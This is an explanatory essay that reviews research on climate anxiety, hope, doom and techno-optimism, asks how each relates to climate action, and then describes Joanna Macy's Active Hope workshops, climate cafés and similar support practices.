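The best known of these surveys is *Climate anxiety in children and young people*, which Caroline Hickman and colleagues published in 2021. They surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, according to the summary in *Hope and Fear* (L’Engle, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026). Three quarters found the future frightening, and 39% were hesitant to have children.

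These figures are less representative of young people in general than they seem. Hickman's team used online panels, which miss young people without internet access. The team also surveyed about 1,000 people in each country, so its averages give Finland as much weight as India.

The 45% figure also depends on a loose question, since a "yes" could mean one bad night or months of missed classes. In 2022, L'Engle and colleagues asked 521 students at a university in northern California how often, in the past two weeks, thinking about the climate and other environmental conditions had affected their sleep, their time with family and friends, or their work. About 42% reported no effect, and fewer than 10% reported that any of these activities had suffered on at least half the days. One Californian university is very different from ten countries, but the more exact wording probably explains much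 of the gap.

Young people who call humanity doomed may also be expressing dread rather than a belief that nothing makes a difference. Of the Californian students, 61% said climate change made them think that "humanity is doomed", but 86% agreed that collective action would help to combat climate change or environmental damage, so nearly half must have agreed with both statements.

### How researchers measure climate anxiety

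Many researchers use the Climate Anxiety Scale, which the American psychologists Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia published in 2020. It has 22 statements, and people rate how often each applies to them, from 1 (never) to 5 (almost always). The statements fall into four parts:

- Cognitive-emotional difficulties (8 statements), such as trouble concentrating, nightmares and crying.
- Functional impairment (5 statements), such as being unable to finish work or school assignments.
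- Personal experience of climate change (3 statements), such as having been directly affected by it.
- Behavioural engagement (6 statements), such as recycling, saving energy and feeling guilty about waste.

Only the first two parts measure distress. Clayton and Karazsia added the behavioural statements to see whether anxiety and action occur together, and found no link in two American studies. Many later researchers have used only the 13 distress statements, which *Factor Structure of the Climate Change Anxiety Scale* treats as the core of the scale.

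Adding up all 22 answers can give a very misleading result. Suppose Ana never loses sleep or concentration over the climate and has not been affected by climate change, so she scores 1 on each of the first 16 statements. She almost always recycles, saves energy and so on, so she scores 5 on each of the last six, for a total of 46. Suppose Ben sometimes has nightmares and trouble concentrating (3 on each of eight statements), and his worry rarely interferes with his work (2 on each of five). He has no personal experience of climate change and never does anything about it, so he scores 1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 43.

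On the full scale, Ana appears more anxious than Ben, although she has no distress. If the researcher asks what each has done for the environment, Ana will list more actions, and anxiety will seem to go with action. On the distress statements alone, Ana would score 13 and Ben 34, so anxiety would seem to go with less action.

### Why studies seem to conflict

*Climate anxiety, pro-environmental behavior, and perceived barriers in university students* (Küplen, Somogyi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by analysing the four parts separately. It uses existing data on 435 students at Colorado State University, who reported which of five kinds of action they had taken to cut their carbon footprint: saving energy and water, using greener transport, consuming less wastefully, changing their diet, and engaging in activism. The average student had taken about two.

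Each extra point on behavioural engagement was associated with about 5% more kinds of action. Neither distress component clearly predicted action in the main analysis, though a second statistical method found a small positive link between cognitive-emotional difficulties and action.

The finding about behavioural engagement is nearly circular, because students who say they try to reduce behaviour that contributes to climate change will usually also say they have cut their carbon footprint. Küplen and colleagues themselves think the behavioural engagement part of the scale measures motivation and identity more than anxiety.

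Two things weaken the finding about distress. Few of the students were very distressed. Their average score for functional impairment was 5.9, and answering "never" to every statement gives a score of 5. The analysis also compared students with the same level of behavioural engagement, which could hide a real effect. Suppose distress makes some students want to help, and wanting to help makes them take the bus. A comparison of students who want to help equally would then show no link between distress and taking the bus, even though distress had led some of them to take it.

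A British study found a much stronger link. *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action* (Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues, 2026) analysed surveys of 2,087 people from 2022 and 2023. It measured anxiety with six statements about distress and none about behaviour, so the misleading overlap in Ana's case cannot explain its results. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to take 13 private actions in the next year, such as living without a car or following a vegan diet. They did the same for three kinds of activism, including supporting disruptive protests.

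Concern and anxiety were both associated with more private action and more activism. Among equally concerned people, those with high anxiety scored 0.75 points higher on private action and 1.23 points higher on activism than those with no anxiety. People with mild anxiety scored in between.

These differences are large, but "high" anxiety in this study meant only that a person's average answer was above "rarely". About 14% of respondents qualified. Someone with fairly mild symptoms could be in the top group, so the study provides little evidence on the common worry that severe anxiety paralyses people. Wolstenholme and colleagues also measured what people expected to do, not what they did. A person who rushed through the survey and ticked the middle of every scale would have been classed as highly anxious and more inclined to activism than average.

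The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. In one, Americans with very little distress reported what they had done, and the analysis controlled for their motivation. In the other, Britons reported what they might do, and the analysis controlled only for their concern and some personal characteristics.

*How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* (2026) pooled 20 studies and found a modest positive link, with an average correlation of 0.24 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This means that differences in anxiety account for about 6% of the differences in behaviour. The results varied so much that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly be anywhere from −0.22 to 0.61. Small studies with weak results also seemed to be missing, perhaps because journals had not published them, but correcting for this barely changed the average.

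Some of the variation comes from the kind of action. In the pooled studies, anxiety correlated at 0.36 with public action such as activism, but only 0.22 with private action. The gap was wider in *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge*, at 0.46 for collective action and 0.13 for individual action. Among private actions, *Climate change anxiety and pro-environmental behaviours* reports correlations of about 0.2 to 0.3 with greener transport and vegetarian meals, but almost none with using less heating and air conditioning. People save energy for many reasons, including the bill, so saving energy is a poor sign of how they feel about the climate.

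Where people live may also matter. Wolstenholme and colleagues cite a survey of 32 countries in which anxious people did more for the environment in 25 countries but were more involved in activism in only 12. Protest is easier and safer in some countries than in others. They also cite an Australian survey in which people who felt more anxious or afraid took less collective action, so the link is not always positive, even in a democracy.

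### Which feelings go with action

"Anxiety" may be too broad a term for the feelings involved. Hogg, Stanley and colleagues' *Clarifying the nature of the association between eco-anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental behaviour*, a study of Australians, found that different parts of eco-anxiety had different links to behaviour. Repetitive thinking about environmental problems and anxiety about one's own impact on the planet predicted action. Worrying about one's own impact is an obvious reason to reduce it, in a way that sleeping badly is not.

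L'Engle and colleagues asked their Californian students about six positive feelings, such as hope, empowerment and determination, and six negative ones, such as anger, guilt and fear. Students with stronger feelings of either kind tended to report more activism, with correlations of 0.31 for positive feelings and 0.33 for negative ones. Students with stronger positive feelings also tended slightly to have stronger negative ones.

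When L'Engle and colleagues considered both kinds of feeling together, positive feelings were somewhat more strongly linked to activism. They suggest that educators should encourage positive feelings. But their list of these feelings included "motivated" and "determined", and motivated people would be expected to do more anyway. Asking anxious people whether they recycle has much the same problem. Their measure of activism was also broad enough to include reading a book about the environment and deciding not to buy a product. Only a quarter of the students had joined protests or done similar advocacy sometimes or often. Just 17% of invited students took part, and those who cared about the climate were probably more likely to reply.

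Other feelings may be linked to less action. *Psycho-social factors associated with climate distress, hope and behavioural intentions* found that young people in Britain with more climate distress were more likely to be activists, but those with stronger "withdrawal emotions" were less likely. If researchers combine distress and withdrawal emotions in a single score, the two associations could cancel out.

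Lohani, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to separate such responses with a newer questionnaire. In *From eco-consciousness to apathy*, they asked 566 students at the University of Utah how they dealt with climate change, and found nine groups of answers that tended to go together. The groups are eco-consciousness, conflict, outcast, spirituality, hope, apathy, doom, overplay (joking about the problem) and withdrawal, and their initials give the ECO-SHADOW inventory its name.

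Doom and apathy were separate in this study, although people often accuse doomers of not caring. Apathetic students agreed with statements such as "I do not care about climate change" and tended to feel little distress about it. Students high in doom thought the problem was too big for them, their efforts were too small to matter, or environmental destruction was unavoidable. They felt more distress than other students and were no more apathetic. Withdrawal, which includes avoiding climate news and distracting oneself with other activities, was also separate, though students high in doom withdrew somewhat more.

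Lohani and colleagues describe doom as an unhelpful response that is unlikely to promote action. They did not test this, because they had no separate measure of what students did. Their closest measure was eco-consciousness, which covers looking for ways to help, encouraging other people and changing one's own behaviour. Doom was unrelated to it, with a correlation of 0.06. Withdrawal was even associated with more eco-consciousness, possibly because that group of statements also includes worrying about future generations.

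This does not show that doomism is harmless, because most of the doom statements are about what one person can do, and only one is about environmental destruction being unavoidable. Mayer and Smith asked about climate change as a whole, and they did find that people who thought it was unstoppable did less about it.

### Does anxiety lead to action, or action to anxiety?

In *Examining the relationship between ecological anxiety and pro-environmental behavior*, Carasso Romano, Sippori and Soroker (2025) surveyed 224 people, mostly members of Israeli environmental groups. Anxiety correlated with collective action at 0.51 and with personal action at 0.30. They offer two possible explanations. Anxious people may act to reduce the danger or regain a sense of control. Or people may become anxious because they act, since campaigning keeps a huge and perhaps uncontrollable problem constantly in mind.

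Some evidence supports the second explanation. Carbon Brief's *What is climate anxiety?* reports that people who regularly see information about climate change, such as climate scientists, journalists and teachers, tend to be more anxious about it. An activist who reads every new report and watches campaigns fail could easily become more anxious than when they joined.

Something else may cause both eco-anxiety and climate action. In *The relationships among nature connectedness, climate anxiety, climate action, climate knowledge*, people who felt closer to nature were both more anxious and more active. Loving a forest may lead someone to fear for it and campaign to protect it, even if the fear doesn't cause the campaigning.

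A one-time survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a few researchers have followed the same people over time. In the most careful of these studies, *Do Climate Anxiety and Pro-Environmental Behaviour Affect One Another?* (McLean, 2024), 700 adults in Australia and New Zealand answered questions once a month for five months. McLean separated lasting differences between people from changes within each person, to test whether people who were more anxious than they usually were in one month did more for the environment than they usually did in the next.

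McLean found that people who had been more anxious about the climate than usual did not detectably change how much they did for the environment the following month. Therapists often recommend environmental action as a remedy for climate anxiety, but people who had done more than usual were not detectably less anxious the following month. McLean concluded that anxiety is unlikely either to make people act or to stop them.

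That conclusion may go too far, because few participants were very anxious and a month may be the wrong interval. The study would probably miss a frightening report that makes someone join a march the same week, or ten years of worry that slowly turn someone into a campaigner. It does count against the idea that every rise in anxiety soon produces more action.

Other studies that followed people over time have found links between anxiety and action. *How Does Eco-Anxiety Relate to Pro-Environmental Behavior?* cites one by Pavani and colleagues (2023), in which anxiety modestly predicted later behaviour. In *The bidirectional relationship between interpersonal climate change discussion and climate change anxiety*, researchers surveyed people twice and found that greater anxiety predicted more talk about climate change later, and vice versa. If the same is true of other kinds of action, both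 explanations are partly right. But two surveys can't easily rule out a lasting trait that makes some people both anxious and talkative.

The best evidence on how activism affects people comes from Britain. *A longitudinal mixed methods investigation into young people's collective environmental action* (Thompson, Curtin and colleagues, 2026) followed 151 environmental activists and volunteers aged 16 to 35, and a comparison group of 90 other young people, for a year. At the start, the activists and volunteers had higher wellbeing than the comparison group, but their feelings about climate change interfered more with their daily lives.

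Six months later, climate distress had risen among the activists and volunteers relative to the comparison group, but their general anxiety and depression had fallen, and they felt more hopeful and more connected to other people. When Thompson and colleagues analyzed activists and volunteers separately, they found the rise in climate distress only among the activists.

By 12 months the pattern had reversed. Relative to the comparison group, a combined score for climate distress and its effect on daily life was lower than at the start, and wellbeing was still higher. The clearest improvement over the year was in how much climate change interfered with daily life. The fall in distress itself could have been due to chance.

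These results fit the idea that activism is upsetting at first and becomes easier to bear, but there are other explanations. Everyone in the activist group was already involved when the study began, so nobody knows how they felt before they joined. The second survey took place in the summer of 2024, when British activists were facing long prison sentences, which would have distressed activists more than anyone else. Only 53% of participants remained after a year, and those who left may have included activists who had burned out.

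Thompson and colleagues also held discussions with 21 young people, and four kept journals. Activists and non-activists alike described fear, sadness and anger about the climate. One activist said, "when I'm angry I will fight back". Non-activists more often said they felt powerless, and some coped by thinking about the climate less. One had wanted to do far more for the environment when younger, but lost hope after hearing 1.5°C described as a tipping point.

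A sample this small cannot show how common these reactions are, but a study of young Filipinos that L'Engle and colleagues cite found a similar pattern. Those with more climate anxiety took more action only if they felt their actions would make a difference. Witte's model predicts the same for frightening messages, and it may help explain why the link between anxiety and action varies so much between studies.

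## When hope lowers effort

If worry leads to action mainly among people who think their actions matter, giving people hope may not make them act, because some reasons for hope leave them nothing to do. Someone who is sure that fusion power will arrive in time has little reason to march for a carbon tax. In Undark's *The Upside of Climate Pessimism*, the environmental psychologist Lorraine Whitmarsh suggests that many people accept there is a major problem but see little they can do themselves, because they have so often heard that "technology will save us."

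Suppose Carla puts the chance of a stable climate at 90%, with or without campaigning by people like her. David puts it at 10% without their campaigning and 30% with it. Carla is far more optimistic, but only David thinks campaigning would help. Someone who puts the chance at 2% whatever people do has as little reason to campaign as Carla.

Hope can also reduce effort by making people feel better. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope?*, describe a theory that hope helps people cope with a threat in two ways. It can keep them working on the problem because success seems possible, or it can simply relieve their distress, which may also make them feel less urgency. People who complain about "hopium" mean the second way.

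### Hope based on denial

Maria Ojala, a psychologist at Örebro University in Sweden, did the best-known research on this distinction. In 2012 she published a study of 723 Swedish teenagers and 381 young adults. According to NAAEE's *Hope Is Important for Engaging Young People in Environmental Issues*, she wanted to know whether hope is associated with environmental action or is only a sign of illusory optimism.

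Ojala compared constructive hope with hope based on denial, the sense that the threat is exaggerated or will go away without much effort. According to Terra Daily's *Tom Rivett-Carnac describes stubborn optimism as grit* (2026), she counted trust in people, institutions and technologies as constructive if the person accepted that the problem was real. In both age groups, constructive hope went with more environmentally friendly behaviour and denial-based hope with less, although denial-based hope was a significant independent predictor only among the teenagers.

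The second result may have little to do with hope. A teenager who thinks the threat is exaggerated has a reason to do nothing about it, whether or not they feel hopeful. Ojala concluded that hope could motivate people "if one controls for denial".

*How Hope and Doubt Affect Climate Change Mobilization* (Marlon, Bloodhart and colleagues, 2019) found a similar split among American adults. In April 2013, the researchers asked people who believed in global warming what, if anything, made them hopeful about reducing it. About a third left the question blank. Of those who answered, 17% said they were not hopeful, 16% mentioned things people were doing, 15% awareness or information, 10% science or technology, and 9% nature or God.

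The researchers turned these answers into statements for a second survey that December and analysed responses from 1,310 people. They measured constructive hope with statements such as "Humanity will rise to the occasion", and what they call false hope with statements such as one that nobody needs to worry because science and technology will solve the problem. They also measured constructive doubt, which is doubt about whether people will do enough, and fatalistic doubt, which is the belief that nothing can help, for example because it is "already too late".

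People with more constructive hope or constructive doubt supported climate policy more and were more willing to sign petitions or contact officials. People with more false hope or fatalistic doubt supported policy less and were less willing to take those actions, and these links were stronger than the ones for constructive hope and doubt.

False hope and fatalistic doubt also tended to occur in the same people, with a correlation of 0.64, although they sound like opposites. Like Carla and the person who sees a 2% chance, people who hold either belief think humans don't control the outcome. Part of the correlation may come from how Marlon and colleagues scored the survey. They counted "don't know" as a middle answer, which could make people with no opinion look mildly inclined to both beliefs. They also excluded only respondents who were very sure that global warming was not happening, so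 some people with false hope may have doubted there was much of a problem.

In 2016, the Australian psychologists Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding tested whether good news makes people complacent, which surveys like these can't show. They found that optimistic messages can reduce people's sense of risk. Climate Communications' *Revolutionary Hope and Optimism* therefore advises against describing progress without also calling for action. Marlon and colleagues recommend talking about the efforts people are making rather than the progress they have made, since someone who hears that emissions are falling may conclude that others are taking care of the problem.

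Optimistic messages can also increase effort. *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior* describes an experiment in which such messages made people more optimistic and led them to actually do more for the environment.

### Scientists who expect technology to solve the problem

The most detailed evidence on hope in technology comes from a survey of 9,199 scientists in 115 countries, led by Fabian Dablander of the London School of Economics. A little more than a quarter of respondents agreed that "advances in technology will largely solve the problems caused by climate change," and 44% disagreed, according to Daily Baltic's *Tech-optimistic scientists are less likely to act on climate* (2026). Agreement was most common in the natural and applied sciences and among scientists with right-wing views. Climate scientists were no less likely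 than other scientists to be techno-optimists.

Dablander's team published the results in *Environmental Research Letters* in October 2026. Techno-optimists were 23% less likely than more sceptical colleagues to take civic action, such as signing petitions or joining demonstrations. They were also 18% less likely to have changed their own lives in ways that cut emissions a lot, for example by giving up meat or taking fewer flights. In the preprint, *Techno-optimistic scientists take fewer climate actions*, the differences were 28% and 20%. Both versions used the same survey, so the size of the gap depends somewhat on the analysis.

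These percentages are relative. If 30% of the sceptics had signed a petition, a rate 23% lower would mean that about 23% of the techno-optimists had. Ball (2026), in *"Tech Optimism" Vs. Realistic Hope*, quotes the published paper's finding that each step up the answer scale was associated with a fall of 3.2 percentage points in civic action, averaged over all the actions. Techno-optimists took less civic action, but many of them still took some.

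Jim Ball, who writes a newsletter for climate campaigners, calls these scientists' attitude "do-nothingism", which is unfair to most of them. UC San Diego reported that 91% of respondents to the same survey wanted fundamental changes to social, political and economic systems. Over a quarter of respondents were techno-optimists, so even if the other 9% were all techno-optimists, most techno-optimists must have wanted such changes.

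Ball has a better point about the wording. The researchers define a techno-optimist as anyone who expects technology to solve most of the problems that climate change causes, and Ball writes that he expects this too. But he rejects the idea that future inventions will make deeper social change unnecessary. The survey statement doesn't specify whether the advances will come by themselves or only if governments pay for them. It also doesn't specify whether technology will cut emissions or only protect people from floods and heat. An engineer who spends her working life improving batteries might well agree with the statement and think of her job as her contribution. If she never goes to a demonstration, she would look inactive on the civic measure.

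The sample is another weakness. Dablander and his colleagues emailed more than 250,000 academics, and fewer than 4% replied. Scientists already active on climate change were probably more likely to reply. The University of Amsterdam (2024) reported that 23% of respondents had taken part in legal protests and 10% in civil disobedience, which is unlikely to be true of scientists in general. The share of techno-optimists may be just as unrepresentative. The comparison between optimists and sceptics is less vulnerable to this problem, but it could still be misleading if, for example, sceptics replied mainly when they were activists while optimists replied for many different reasons.

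The scientists also answered only once, so nobody can tell whether their faith in technology came before their flying. That faith may make them feel free to fly, or those who enjoy distant conferences may believe in clean aviation because it justifies the trips.

Political views could explain part of the gap. Scientists on the right were more likely to be techno-optimists, and they may also do less about climate change because they dislike regulation or don't feel at home among protesters. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of techno-optimism statistically, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured well.

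A Dutch study, *Techno-Optimism Reduces Willingness to Address Climate Change*, suggests that politics does not fully explain the link. It used a sample of 23,395 people, weighted to match the population, and estimated that believing technology alone was enough made people 18.7% less likely to be willing to give 1% of their monthly household income to address climate change. The effect was much smaller on the political right, where few people were willing to pay anyway. If politics fully explained the link, it should have disappeared among people with similar political views. However, the study measured willingness to pay, not actual payments. *Expressing intentions is not climate action* (Dablander, Lange and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to climate research in general. The survey of scientists has an advantage here because it asked what people had already done.

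Another possible explanation is that people who were never very worried about the climate do little for that reason, and also find it easy to believe in a technological solution. But techno-optimism may itself make people less worried, and one survey can't show which happened.

### Would it matter if the optimists were right?

In *Technological Optimism and the Unspoken Abandonment of Paris* (Anderson, 2026), the climate scientist Kevin Anderson summarises objections to the comments he made to the *Guardian* about the study. His critics said that solar power was once commercially unproven too, whereas few countries have ever deliberately reduced their consumption. They argued that it would be circular to demand that a technology be proven on a planetary scale before anyone relies on it. They also said that campaigns for lifestyle changes might reduce public support for climate policy so much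 that emissions end up higher.

Anderson accepts that much of this deserves serious consideration and that the world must deploy technology rapidly, but he replies that there is too little time. He argues that to have any chance of staying within 2°C, the world would have to cut emissions every year much faster than it did at the height of the Covid pandemic, and that technology alone can't do that. He thinks the wealthy should make most of the changes in consumption, since many poorer households already have to choose between food and heat.

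The survey can't settle this argument about whether technology will be enough. But even if it will be, people may be wrong to leave it to others. Solar panels became cheap partly because governments subsidised them for decades, and people had to campaign and vote for those subsidies. The philosopher John Danaher makes a related distinction in *Techno-Optimism*, rejecting the strong forms of the view and defending a modest one that depends on what people do.

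Faith in technology probably does more harm among politicians than among scientists. In *Why relying on new technology won't save the planet* (2020), Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson argue that repeated promises of new technology have allowed governments to delay. Ball gives the early example of the first President Bush, who resisted binding limits on emissions before the 1992 Rio Earth Summit and argued that research and markets would solve the problem. Bush also reportedly said that the American way of life was not up for negotiation, so he may have used the promise of technology to justify a position he held mainly for other reasons.

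### Is worry a better predictor than hope?

Climate writers sometimes say that worry predicts behaviour better than hope does. One source for this is a 2024 paper in *Ecopsychology* by Ojala and Jala Rizeq. They asked 277 young people in Sweden and 134 in Qatar, all aged 16 to 19, how worried and how hopeful they were about climate change, and what they did about it.

In Sweden, worry correlated with climate-friendly behaviour at 0.57, which is strong for a study of this kind, while hope had no significant link with behaviour. In Qatar, the correlations were 0.36 for worry and 0.29 for hope, but the sample had only 134 people, so that difference could easily be due to chance. Only the Swedish sample clearly supports the claim that worry is more strongly linked to behaviour than hope is. In Qatar, hope predicted behaviour only among people who were very worried.

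Ojala and Rizeq acknowledge that they used a convenience sample and measured each feeling with a single question. A single question is a particular problem for hope because it doesn't separate constructive hope from hope based on denial. The study therefore compares worry with a mixture of the two, whose opposite effects could cancel out.

Swedish teenagers who were more hopeful had fewer negative feelings and were more satisfied with their lives. A critic of hope could call that comfort without action. *Does it help to hope (in the context of climate change)?*, a post on the psychology blog Mindwise, argues that hope makes people feel better without solving their problems. But people who feel better may also keep campaigning longer, which a one-time survey would miss.

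Pessimism can even help some people perform better. Psychologists call people who imagine the worst and then work to prevent it "defensive pessimists". Undark describes a 2008 experiment in which defensive pessimists did better at a word puzzle after imagining a bad outcome than a good one. No one has studied how they respond to a problem like climate change, where one person's preparation can't prevent the bad outcome.

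### Which kinds of hope survive

Geiger and colleagues combined the results of 46 studies and found that hope correlated weakly with climate engagement overall, at 0.18. The correlation varied widely with the kind of hope. It was 0.40 for hope about actions people could take, alone or with others, 0.13 for hope about climate change in general, and −0.40 for hope based on denial.

The figure of 0.40 probably overstates the effect of hope, because people who feel hopeful about taking action are likely to want to take it already. Experiments avoid that problem, and they show a much smaller effect. On average, attempts to raise hope increased engagement by 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of a group of 100 people up about three places. Messages that society could deal with climate change had no clear effect, and messages that action could keep conditions as they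 are may have reduced engagement slightly.

Two longer programmes, a training course and a computer simulation, did much better, with an average gain of 0.49. But neither study had a control group. Participants were only compared before and after the programme, so some of the gain could have come from their wanting to please the researchers.

It is also unclear from the experiments whether hope itself increased engagement. Once Geiger and colleagues excluded one unusual result, messages that raised hope more did not increase engagement more. A story about a successful campaign, like the efficacy exercise that Goldwert and colleagues tested, may make people more hopeful and more active without the hope causing the activity.

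On this evidence, only hope that depends on denying the problem has a strong link to inaction. The link is less clear for hope that technology will solve the problem, because such hope could mean either that people need do nothing or that they have something worth building. Hope in what people can do seems harmless at worst. It is still unknown whether it sustains effort over the years, because every correlational study that Geiger and colleagues found surveyed people only once, and just one dealt with climate activists.

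Many people feel both hope and fear, so asking which works better presents a false choice. In Marlon and colleagues' second survey, constructive hope was more strongly linked to willingness to act among people who had more constructive doubt. They thought humanity could reduce the problem but weren't confident that enough people would act, which gave them a reason to join in. Neither Carla's kind of hope nor fear of something nobody can change gives people that reason.

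Some people act without hope. Marlon and colleagues cite interviews in which researchers asked people at a climate march what gave them hope that the world could reduce global warming. Some named particular policies. Others said they became hopeful only when they arrived and saw how many people felt as they did. A third group was still not hopeful and had come from a sense of duty, which is close to what Macy and Johnstone mean by active hope.

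## Active hope and other ways to continue without optimism

Joanna Macy, an American scholar of Buddhism and systems theory, spent more than four decades helping people keep working on dangers that made them despair. Her own despair lasted about a year and began at a symposium held by the ocean explorer Jacques Cousteau, where one exhibit after another overwhelmed her. Stephanie Kaza, an environmental scholar who worked with her, tells the story in Mind & Life Podcast's *Systems Change* (2026). Later, while leading a workshop for academics, Macy abandoned the script and asked them what they really felt about the world. She wrote a pamphlet about what she called "despair work", and European activists who feared nuclear war photocopied it by the thousand.

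According to the Work That Reconnects Network's *From Despair to Empowerment*, Macy and two colleagues, the psychologist Chellis Glendinning and the activist Fran Peavey, observed that people became more ready to act after sharing their fear and anguish in a group. They built a workshop on this in the late 1970s, and Macy's handbook, *Despair and Personal Power in the Nuclear Age* (1983), explained how to run it. Environmental campaigners soon adopted the method, which has been called the Work That Reconnects since 1998. Macy died in July 2025, but facilitators still run the workshops, including Jess Serrante, whom the Buddhist magazine Tricycle interviewed after Macy's death.

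The book *Active Hope* grew out of a visit Macy made in 2008 to Chris Johnstone, a British resilience specialist with a background in mental health care. He interviewed her about how to reach people who would never attend a workshop, and they published the book in 2012. They revised it in 2022 because they thought the outlook had become much worse. In the first edition they had suggested that people might prevent a catastrophic collapse if they acted in time, but they now thought one was already unfolding. Readers had also told Johnstone that the "Great Turning", the book's name for a worldwide shift to a society that sustains life, sounded like a fairy tale. Macy and Johnstone had lost some of their own optimism, but they kept the practice, and the new edition asks readers to consider what it would look like if the Great Turning were happening through them.

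### Hope as something people do

On the website for their book Active Hope, Macy and Johnstone distinguish two meanings of hope. One is the belief that a good outcome is reasonably likely, and people who need this belief before they commit themselves will do nothing when the odds are poor. The other is desire, or knowing what one would like to happen. Active hope starts from desire. People look clearly at reality, decide which direction they want things to move in, and then act to move them that way. Macy and Johnstone write that because this doesn't require optimism, people can do it "even in areas where we feel hopeless".

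In ordinary usage, someone who hopes for an outcome believes it is at least possible. Macy and Johnstone don't require that belief. They advise readers to let intention guide them rather than weigh their chances first.

That advice helps people start but doesn't help them choose where. Suppose Emma has one free evening a week and two campaigns to choose from. They would do equal good if they succeeded, and each has a 5% chance of success without her. Her help would raise the first campaign's chance to 6% and leave the second's unchanged. If she wants both outcomes equally, she can't choose by desire alone and needs to estimate how much difference she would make to each. The first step, a clear view of reality, could include that estimate, but readers who take the advice about odds literally could skip it.

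### The four stages

Macy arranged the workshop as a spiral of four stages that people can repeat. A workshop may last two hours or a weekend, and Macy once ran two-week trainings. Facilitators begin by agreeing with the group that everything said will stay confidential.

The first stage is gratitude. In pairs or in a circle, people talk about what they value in their lives and what motivates them. In a common exercise called open sentences, one person completes an unfinished sentence aloud while a partner listens. Facilitators put gratitude first because they think it steadies people for what follows.

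In the second stage, called honouring pain for the world, participants write or talk about what frightens, saddens or angers them. Johnstone compares this to opening the door to a visitor most people keep outside.

The third stage, seeing with new eyes, consists mostly of imagination exercises. Participants might picture the world as a hawk sees it. In the Council of All Beings, which Macy and the Australian activist John Seed created in 1985 for rainforest campaigners, people speak on behalf of other living things. Facilitators also explain the previous stage by saying that people hurt for the world because they are part of it. Johnstone distinguishes "me feelings", which come from a person's own story, from "us feelings", which come from belonging to a family, a group or the living world.

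In the last stage, going forth, each person chooses a next step, which can be very small, and tells the group. At this point, the Active Hope online course teaches planning and ways to prevent burnout, according to the outline on ActiveHope.Training's *Would you like to become more engaged, encouraged, enlivened and empowered*.

The best-known exercise in the second stage is the Truth Mandala, which dates from a tense workshop near Frankfurt on the day Germany reunified in 1990. Macy and Molly Brown give full instructions in *Truth Mandala* (2014). Between 20 and 40 people sit close together in a circle. The guide places four objects inside it: a stone for fear, dead leaves for sorrow, a thick stick for anger, and an empty bowl for whatever people feel is missing. A cushion in the middle is for anything else.

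People step into the circle one at a time, in no set order, pick up an object and either speak briefly or hold it in silence. Nobody has to enter. The others say "I hear you" or "I'm with you", but they do not reply to what anyone has said, then or later. They also avoid too much comforting, because a person in tears may take it as a signal to stop.

After about an hour and a half, the guide tells the group what else the objects stood for. Sorrow also expressed love, since people mourn only what they care about. Fear took courage to admit, anger came from a passion for justice, and the empty bowl made room for something new. No object stands for hope. Macy and Brown suggest telling participants, "If we didn't have hope, we wouldn't be here." They also advise letting the group rest afterwards and do another activity before anyone goes home.

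### Does sharing distress free energy?

Macy and Brown's guide tells participants that without truth-telling "we grow confused and numb". In Johnstone's fuller account, people he has interviewed say that the state of the world is too painful to look at, that they could do nothing about it anyway, or that it has little to do with them. He thinks they lose energy by shutting out the pain and recover it when they stop shutting it out. An extract from the book, *The Work That Reconnects*, adds that facing distress changes its meaning but does not make it disappear. The work would therefore have succeeded for a participant who went home just as sad but campaigned harder.

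The first of the theory's two claims is that unspoken distress numbs people. It would count against this claim if people who kept their distress to themselves campaigned as much as those who voiced it. Lohani and colleagues' survey of Utah students provides a little evidence of this kind, since students who avoided climate news and distracted themselves were, if anything, slightly more likely to look for ways to help.

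Macy's second claim is that sharing distress releases energy for action. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to the full workshop or to one without the second stage, then recording how many hours each group campaigned over the next six months. If the hours were the same, any benefit would have to come from something else, such as good company or making a plan. Voicing distress may not always help. In randomised trials, people who talked through a traumatic event in a single session soon afterwards were no less likely to develop post-traumatic stress than people who did not. Those trials don't settle Macy's claim, because the climate danger is continuing and workshop participants do more than talk.

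### Cafés, ten steps and regenerative culture

Several other groups help people to face climate distress together. They differ most in how much they expect anyone to do afterwards.

| Practice | Who leads | What people do | Is action required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work That Reconnects | A facilitator, who also takes part | Go through the four stages | People choose an action at the end, but nobody checks |
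| Climate café | Usually one or two trained facilitators | Talk about their feelings | No, and facilitators often steer talk away from it |
| Good Grief Network | Facilitators, with members supporting one another | Work through ten steps, usually one a week | The last step is to put effort into something meaningful |
| Extinction Rebellion's regenerative culture | Members of each local group | Check on one another, rest, and support people after arrests | The group exists to protest, but members choose their roles |

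Many British climate cafés follow a model from the Climate Psychology Alliance, an association of therapists and researchers. The Open University, which has planned sessions for its students, describes the cafés as a place to discuss feelings "without being directed to action or problem-solving". The idea is that people who rush to solutions may be avoiding their feelings. Some cafés in Canada, however, connect the conversation to joint climate action.

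LaUra Schmidt and Aimee Lewis Reau founded the Good Grief Network in the United States in 2016 and modelled its programme partly on Alcoholics Anonymous. In the first step, members accept how severe the predicament is. Later steps cover uncertainty, mortality and the harm that members have themselves caused. Action comes last. The order resembles Macy's, except that she begins with gratitude.

Extinction Rebellion's ten principles include regenerative culture, which involves caring for its members. This care supports the protest, because a movement that asks people to risk arrest will lose them if it wears them out. A climate café can succeed even if nobody takes action afterwards, but a local Extinction Rebellion group that only looked after its members would have failed at its main purpose.

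### Solnit's uncertainty and Marvel's courage

Two American writers have offered reasons to continue that don't depend on a workshop. Rebecca Solnit's *Hope in the Dark*, first published in 2004, bases hope on the fact that nobody knows what will happen. Solnit argues that optimists and pessimists both have an excuse not to act, since optimists think things will be fine without their help and pessimists think nothing can help. The title comes from Virginia Woolf, who wrote during the First World War that the future was dark. Solnit takes "dark" to mean unknowable rather than terrible.

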